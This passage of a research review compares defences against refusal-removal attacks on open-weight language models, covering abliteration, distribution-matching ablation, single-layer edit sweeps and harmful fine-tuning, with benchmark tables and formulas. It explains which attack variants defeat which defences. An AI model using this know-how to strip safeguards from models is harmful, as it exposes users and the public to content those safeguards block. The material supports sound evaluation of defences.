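Redundancy had no clear advantage in the repeated-estimation test on Llama 3. The attack succeeded up to 60% of the time against a model trained with ReFAT, which teaches it to refuse without its refusal direction. This was almost as often as against the model with decoys. After eight rounds, the ReFAT model's replies were also worse, scoring 4.0 out of 10 compared with 5.8 for the model with decoys. But ReFAT removes only one direction at a time during training, and Muhamed and colleagues did not test Coalson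 and Hong's method, which builds up ten directions.

Hiding also protects mainly against attackers who compare average activations. Wollschläger and colleagues' gradient search looks for directions that change the model's replies, and Kazemi and colleagues tested single neurons in the same way. Such searches could succeed even if the direction doesn't show up in the averages. Decoys take much less work than retraining, though, and a developer could combine the two. Truong suggests adding aliases to a method that strengthens refusal. Neither hiding nor redundancy helps if the unprotected weights are already public, because an attacker can edit the older version.

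### The cost to detectors and researchers

A clear internal signal is useful to defenders too. A host can use it to screen prompts, as with the single neuron described earlier. Researchers use such signals to study why a model refuses and whether further training has weakened its safety. If a developer hides the signal, a detector built on the difference in means may stop working, and a researcher may mistake a decoy for the real mechanism. Earlier work cited by Brugere and colleagues showed that reshaping a model's activations can make internal classifiers fail without changing the model's behaviour.

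A developer can limit this drawback by training new detectors on the protected model and keeping the original for research. Outside researchers would have only the protected version, and would need to know about the defence to interpret their measurements correctly. Disclosing the defence would also help attackers, although Muhamed and colleagues already assume that an attacker knows the model contains decoys.

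## Do the defences hold against an attacker who adapts?

An adaptive attacker knows which defence a model has and searches it again for a weak point. Few developers test their defences against such an attacker. Brugere and colleagues surveyed earlier defences against abliteration and found that each study had tried at most one attack of that kind, on at most five models. They then tested seven defences, including their own method, INSEP, against the same five attacks on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

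### Seven defences, five attacks

Three of the other six defences target abliteration: ReFAT, abliteration-resistant tuning and refusal aliases. The remaining three are broader. Circuit breakers train a model to divert its activations from their usual pattern when it processes harmful content. Latent adversarial training teaches a model to behave safely while an optimiser disturbs its activations. Booster aims to limit the damage from harmful fine-tuning.

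Four of the five attacks edit the weights. The first removes the averaged refusal direction, the second (affine concept editing) removes the same direction with an offset, and the third removes several directions found with a self-organising map. For each of these three, the attacker tries many layers and keeps the one where the edit removes the most refusal with the least disturbance to harmless replies. The fourth attack uses the automated tool Heretic. In the fifth, prefilling, the attacker writes the opening of the model's reply.

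Brugere and colleagues trained every defence three times on each model and repeated most attacks with three different samples of prompts, which gave 33 measurements of harm per defence and model. A classifier rated the harmfulness of the replies from 0 to 1. Because a model that produces gibberish also rates as harmless, they combined harm with other measures:

score = (1 − harm) × min(coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × min(1, MMLU with defence / MMLU without)

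Directness is the share of replies that try to answer the question asked. Suppose a model has a harm rating of 0.1, its worst fault is refusing 20% of harmless requests, and it keeps 98% of its MMLU score. Its score is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.98, or about 0.71.

The table averages the results over the models. The last column gives the worst fault that each defence showed in any one model.

| Defence | Harm, average attack | Score, average attack | Score, strongest attack | Worst fault in any model |
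|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 22% over-refusal |
| Circuit breakers | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 38% incoherent |
| Abliteration-resistant tuning | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 33% not direct |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 87% over-refusal |
| Booster | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 90% incoherent |
| No defence | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.17 | 10% over-refusal |
| ReFAT | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 7% over-refusal |
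| Refusal aliases (seven models) | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 83% not direct |

INSEP had the best average score on all eight models. Against the strongest attack, it came first on seven, and circuit breakers narrowly beat it on Mistral 7B. INSEP did worst on Mistral, where harm ratings ranged from 0.23 to 0.37 depending on the attack.

### Where the other defences failed

Each of the other six defences scored below the undefended model on at least one of the eight models. Some of the lowest harm ratings came from models that had largely stopped working. After latent adversarial training, the smallest Llama had a harm rating of 0.003, but it refused 87% of harmless requests. With refusal aliases, Gemma 2 2B had a rating of 0.007 and gave a direct answer only 17% of the time.

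How well latent adversarial training appears to work also depends heavily on the choice of attack. With this defence, the average harm rating was 0.04 under affine concept editing and 0.44 under ordinary removal of the refusal direction. Both attacks use the same estimate of that direction and differ only in how they remove it. A developer who tested only affine concept editing would have thought the defence nearly perfect.

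Circuit breakers worked on some models and had almost no effect on others. When the direction was removed, Qwen2.5-7B had a harm rating of 0.80 with or without circuit breakers. In the smallest Llama, they lowered the rating from 0.45 to 0.10.

ReFAT kept replies coherent but left the models more vulnerable on average than they were with no defence. This is hard to reconcile with the original study by Yu and colleagues, in which ReFAT sharply reduced the attack's success. ReFAT has no public code, so Brugere and colleagues rebuilt it from the paper's description. The results may differ because of the rebuilt version, the models or the attack.

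### How fair was the comparison?

The team that invented INSEP also designed the benchmark, and some of their choices favoured INSEP. Its training includes a specific loss against prefilling, one of the five attacks. Even without that attack, INSEP had the highest average score, at 0.79 to 0.54 for the runner-up. Abliteration-resistant tuning was more clearly disadvantaged, because the benchmark tested it alone although its inventors proposed it as an addition to other defences. On six of the eight models, it also ran at a learning rate that, by the benchmark team's own account, is too low for the kind of training used.

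Default settings explain part of the gap. Brugere and colleagues made 100 attempts to find better settings for each of five methods on Qwen2.5-7B. The best score rose from 0.46 to 0.76 for circuit breakers, from 0.42 to 0.74 for aliases, and from 0.61 to 0.73 for abliteration-resistant tuning. None reached the 0.86 that INSEP had scored with its default settings.

The tuned circuit breakers also had a weakness. Four of the attacks produced harm ratings of at most 0.03, but removing the averaged direction produced 0.82. The search for good settings had measured only affine concept editing and prefilling, so it did not penalise settings that left this weakness.

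### Looking where the defence did not train

INSEP makes harmful and harmless activations overlap at the last token before the reply, but an attacker can measure the refusal direction at an earlier token. When Brugere and colleagues let the attacker search the last five tokens as well as the layers of the smallest Llama, the highest harm rating for INSEP was 0.33. The same attack reached 0.54 against abliteration-resistant tuning, 0.78 against circuit breakers and 0.80 with no defence. Training INSEP on all five positions lowered its rating to 0.13 but took more than three times as many steps.

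Using different prompts helped the attacker less. Most of the attacks estimated the direction from the same public prompt collections that INSEP had used for training, which could have made the defence look stronger than it is. In a separate test on the smallest Llama, an attacker who used a different collection reached a harm rating of only 0.03, compared with 0.49 on the undefended model.

The benchmark does not include an attacker who uses gradients to search the defended model for a new direction, as Wollschläger and colleagues did on ordinary models. It also leaves out pruning, overriding and the repeated rounds of estimation that often defeated decoys. When Muhamed and colleagues used such rounds against trained defences on Llama 3 8B, even the best defence failed up to 58% of the time.

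The largest omission is harmful fine-tuning, which Brugere and colleagues treat as a separate threat. They ran one small test, training the smallest Llama on harmful data for 100 steps. Harm ratings ended between 0.71 and 0.79 for all seven defences, compared with 0.73 for the undefended model. INSEP's rating was 0.72, though none of the benchmark's five standard attacks had pushed it above 0.15 on that model. An attacker who can briefly fine-tune the model therefore gains little from studying these defences.

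### Matching the whole distribution

Removing a direction uses only the average difference between harmful and harmless activations. *Efficient Refusal Ablation in LLM through Optimal Transport* (Nanfack, Belilovsky and Dohmatob, 2026) also matches the spread of harmful activations around their average to that of harmless ones. Like Arbitrary-Rank Ablation, the attack aims to make later layers process harmful prompts as if they were harmless, without assuming that refusal lies along one direction.

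For a single number, the change is

T(x) = m₂ + (s₂ / s₁)(x − m₁)

where m₁ and s₁ are the mean and standard deviation on harmful prompts, and m₂ and s₂ are those on harmless ones. Suppose the harmful values have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2, and the harmless ones have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. A harmful value of 8 becomes 3, and a value of 4 becomes 1. Both are ordinary harmless values. Projection would turn both into 0, which is two standard deviations below the harmless mean.

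For whole activations, the ratio s₂ / s₁ becomes a matrix that also accounts for how the coordinates vary together. An attacker cannot estimate thousands of these relationships from 128 prompts of each kind, so Nanfack and colleagues keep only the few directions along which the activations vary most. Two directions worked best in Llama-2 13B. With ten, perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, rose from about 8 to 45.

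The table shows attack success rates in per cent on HarmBench, judged by Llama Guard 2.

| Model | One direction removed at every layer | Distribution matched at two layers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 70.7 | 80.4 |
| Llama-2 13B | 46.5 | 83.8 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 72.7 | 83.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.9 | 81.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 79.5 | 83.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 57.6 | 75.9 |

The attack beat the baseline on all six models, but the baseline may be weak. Nanfack and colleagues measured the refusal direction only at the last token, whereas Arditi and colleagues searched several positions and reported a 61.0% attack success rate on Llama-2 13B, using a different judge. Matching two layers also made some models worse at predicting text. In Llama-2 7B, perplexity on general text rose from 9.2 to 15.9.

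Nanfack and colleagues did not try the attack on any defended model. INSEP would be an interesting target because it hides the difference between the two groups' averages but leaves other differences. Matching the full distributions is a different change from removing one direction, and its effect on INSEP is hard to predict.

### Ninety-six attempts at one layer

An attacker with the weights can also try many simple edits and keep whatever works. Kuo and colleagues abliterated each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B separately, at three strengths, which gave 96 edited models. They counted the attack as a success if any of these models gave a harmful reply.

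Young cites a result in which this attack succeeded 79–98% of the time against models with defences against harmful fine-tuning. It succeeded 99% of the time without a defence and 65% of the time against abliteration-resistant tuning alone.

Taking the best of 96 attempts overstates what one edited model can do, so Kuo and colleagues also chose edits in advance, using separate prompts. Against a defence called SEAM, the best single edit succeeded on 58% of requests in one test set, 84% in another and only 8% in a third. With five edits, the rates were 69%, 95% and 90%. An attacker therefore needs only a handful of edited models, but someone who wants to publish just one may do much worse than the best-of-96 rate.

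The measured success rate also depends on which judge scores the replies. Against tamper-resistant training, the full search succeeded 26% of the time on one test set when HarmBench's classifier was the judge. The search succeeded 83% of the time in a separate experiment that used prompts from the same collection but a different judge. The defended models may have differed between the experiments, but the success rate against the undefended model also rose, from 85% to 99%.

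### Guarding against fine-tuning

Tamper-resistant training simulates the attack it wants to prevent. At each step, it fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for several steps, measures how harmful the copy has become, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. SEAM tries to make the attack backfire. Let g₁ be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and g₂ the gradient of the loss on ordinary ones. A fine-tuning step of size η towards harmful answers changes the ordinary loss by about

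−η (g₁ · g₂)

SEAM trains the model so that the gradients of the harmful-task loss and the ordinary loss point in opposite directions. Their dot product is then negative, so an attacker who trains the model on harmful tasks raises its ordinary loss and damages it.

Neither defence does much to address abliteration, which takes no gradient steps on harmful answers. Protection against fine-tuning was also only partial. When Kuo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful, the attack succeeded 77% of the time with no defence and 50% after tamper-resistant training. Adding abliteration-resistant tuning lowered that to 43% and held the 96-edit attack to a 67% success rate. Tamper-resistant training also reduced the model's MMLU score from 68.0% to 47.4%.

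Results like these may not hold against a more persistent attacker. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) argues that defences against malicious fine-tuning weaken as training continues, and Young cites earlier work in which small changes to an attack's settings overcame defences that had been claimed to be durable.

### Guarded knowledge and absent knowledge

All these defences leave harmful knowledge in the weights and block access to it. Kuo and colleagues argue that simple attacks succeed because the attacker only has to remove the block. SEAM, for example, is trained with a loss that makes harmful answers less likely, which is a form of unlearning. Single-layer edits still brought those answers back, so the training had suppressed the knowledge without erasing it.

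Filtering removes documents about a dangerous subject from the training data. If the model never acquires the knowledge, an attacker cannot recover it by removing a direction or forcing a neuron. The attacker has to supply the knowledge by training the model on new documents or putting them in the prompt. For a specialised subject, that takes far more effort and expertise than abliteration.

Filtering cannot prevent harm that needs only general skills, such as writing a convincing fraudulent email, and it may remove knowledge that doctors or security researchers need. It also has to be done before training, so it cannot repair a finished model. Kuo and colleagues call for defences that eliminate harmful knowledge but did not test filtering. The nearest evidence that Young cites is from a 1.7-billion-parameter model, which resisted abliteration most when its pretraining included a full set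 of safety measures.

### How scores mislead

Many of the attack success rates come from a search for refusal phrases. Researchers often check such a measure against human labels with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Young cites a study in which keyword searches scored 0.37 against human labels, the WildGuard classifier scored 0.61 and fine-tuned language-model judges scored about 0.81. Kappa can be low even when judges rarely disagree. If two judges each label 95% of replies as refusals, they would agree 90.5% of the time by chance, so 94% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.37.

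Keyword searches seem to work better on ordinary models than on edited ones. In Young's data, their agreement with WildGuard fell from a kappa of 0.73 on the original models to 0.39 on 42 abliterated ones. Over full replies, the keyword search gave a refusal rate 8.4 percentage points higher than WildGuard's, mainly because edited models answer the request but add warnings late in the reply. When the search was limited to the first 100 tokens, the average gap nearly disappeared, but the two measures still differed by 7 points for a typical model. No human labelled these replies, so the comparison cannot show which measure was right.

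Brugere and colleagues tested two defended versions of the smallest Llama on 500 harmful prompts and read the replies on which a keyword search and a language-model judge disagreed. After abliteration-resistant tuning, there were 180 disagreements. In 163 of them, the model had dodged the question without a refusal phrase, and the keyword search counted this as compliance, which overstates the attack's success. With INSEP, there were 54 disagreements. The judge was wrong in 41 of them, mostly because it labelled a harmful answer as a refusal, which understates the attack's success.

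Even a correct count of refusals does not measure how dangerous a model is. Of the replies from Young's edited models that WildGuard did not label as refusals, HarmBench's classifier labelled about three quarters as harmful, and about two thirds were cut off by the length limit. Young cites a study of security tasks in which removing a direction raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but the task score only from 0.46 to 0.50. Abliteration is therefore less worrying for a weak model than the success rates suggest, but a capable model already has the ability to do what it refuses to do.

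### Which attacks each defence has faced

In the table below, decimals are average harm ratings from the benchmark by Brugere and colleagues, with fine-tuning tested only on the smallest Llama. Percentages are attack success rates from other tests, and a range covers different models, judges or versions of the attack. The decimals and percentages are not comparable. A dash marks a combination with no known result.

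The overriding column has no results for defended models, although the attack worked well on ordinary ones. Defences that spread refusal over neurons have mostly been tested against pruning, and those that protect or hide a direction have mostly been tested against removal of directions. When a defence was tested against the other kind of attack, as Distributed Safety Alignment was, its protection sometimes disappeared.

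| Defence | One direction | Several directions | Pruning | Overriding | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.42 | 41–89% | 77–98% | 0.73; 77% |
| ReFAT | 0.64; 10–21% | 0.52; up to 60% | – | – | 0.77 |
| DeepRefusal | 0–37% | – | – | – | – |
| Ten directions removed in turn (Coalson and Hong) | up to 17% | 1%, known directions only | Harms other abilities more | – | – |
| Longer refusals | 3–9% not refused | – | – | – | – |
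| Abliteration-resistant tuning | 0.37; 65% | 0.35 | – | – | 0.76; 77% |
| Attention-head dropout | – | – | Weaker effect, heads only | – | – |
| SafeNeuron | 36–94% | – | 6–97% | – | – |
| Distributed Safety Alignment | 5–92% | – | 1–12%, text models | – | – |
| *Mask2Shield* | – | – | under 1% to 14% | – | – |
| NeuronGuard | – | – | 4–9% | – | – |
| Refusal aliases | 0.13 | 0.13 | – | – | 0.72 |
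| Decoys | 0–8% | up to 65% | – | – | – |
| INSEP | 0.08 | 0.11 | – | – | 0.72 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.28; 5% | 0.24; 26% | – | – | 0.71 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.44 | 0.14 | – | – | 0.79 |
| Booster | 0.35 | 0.23 | – | – | 0.76 |
| Tamper-resistant training | 26–83% | – | – | – | 50% |
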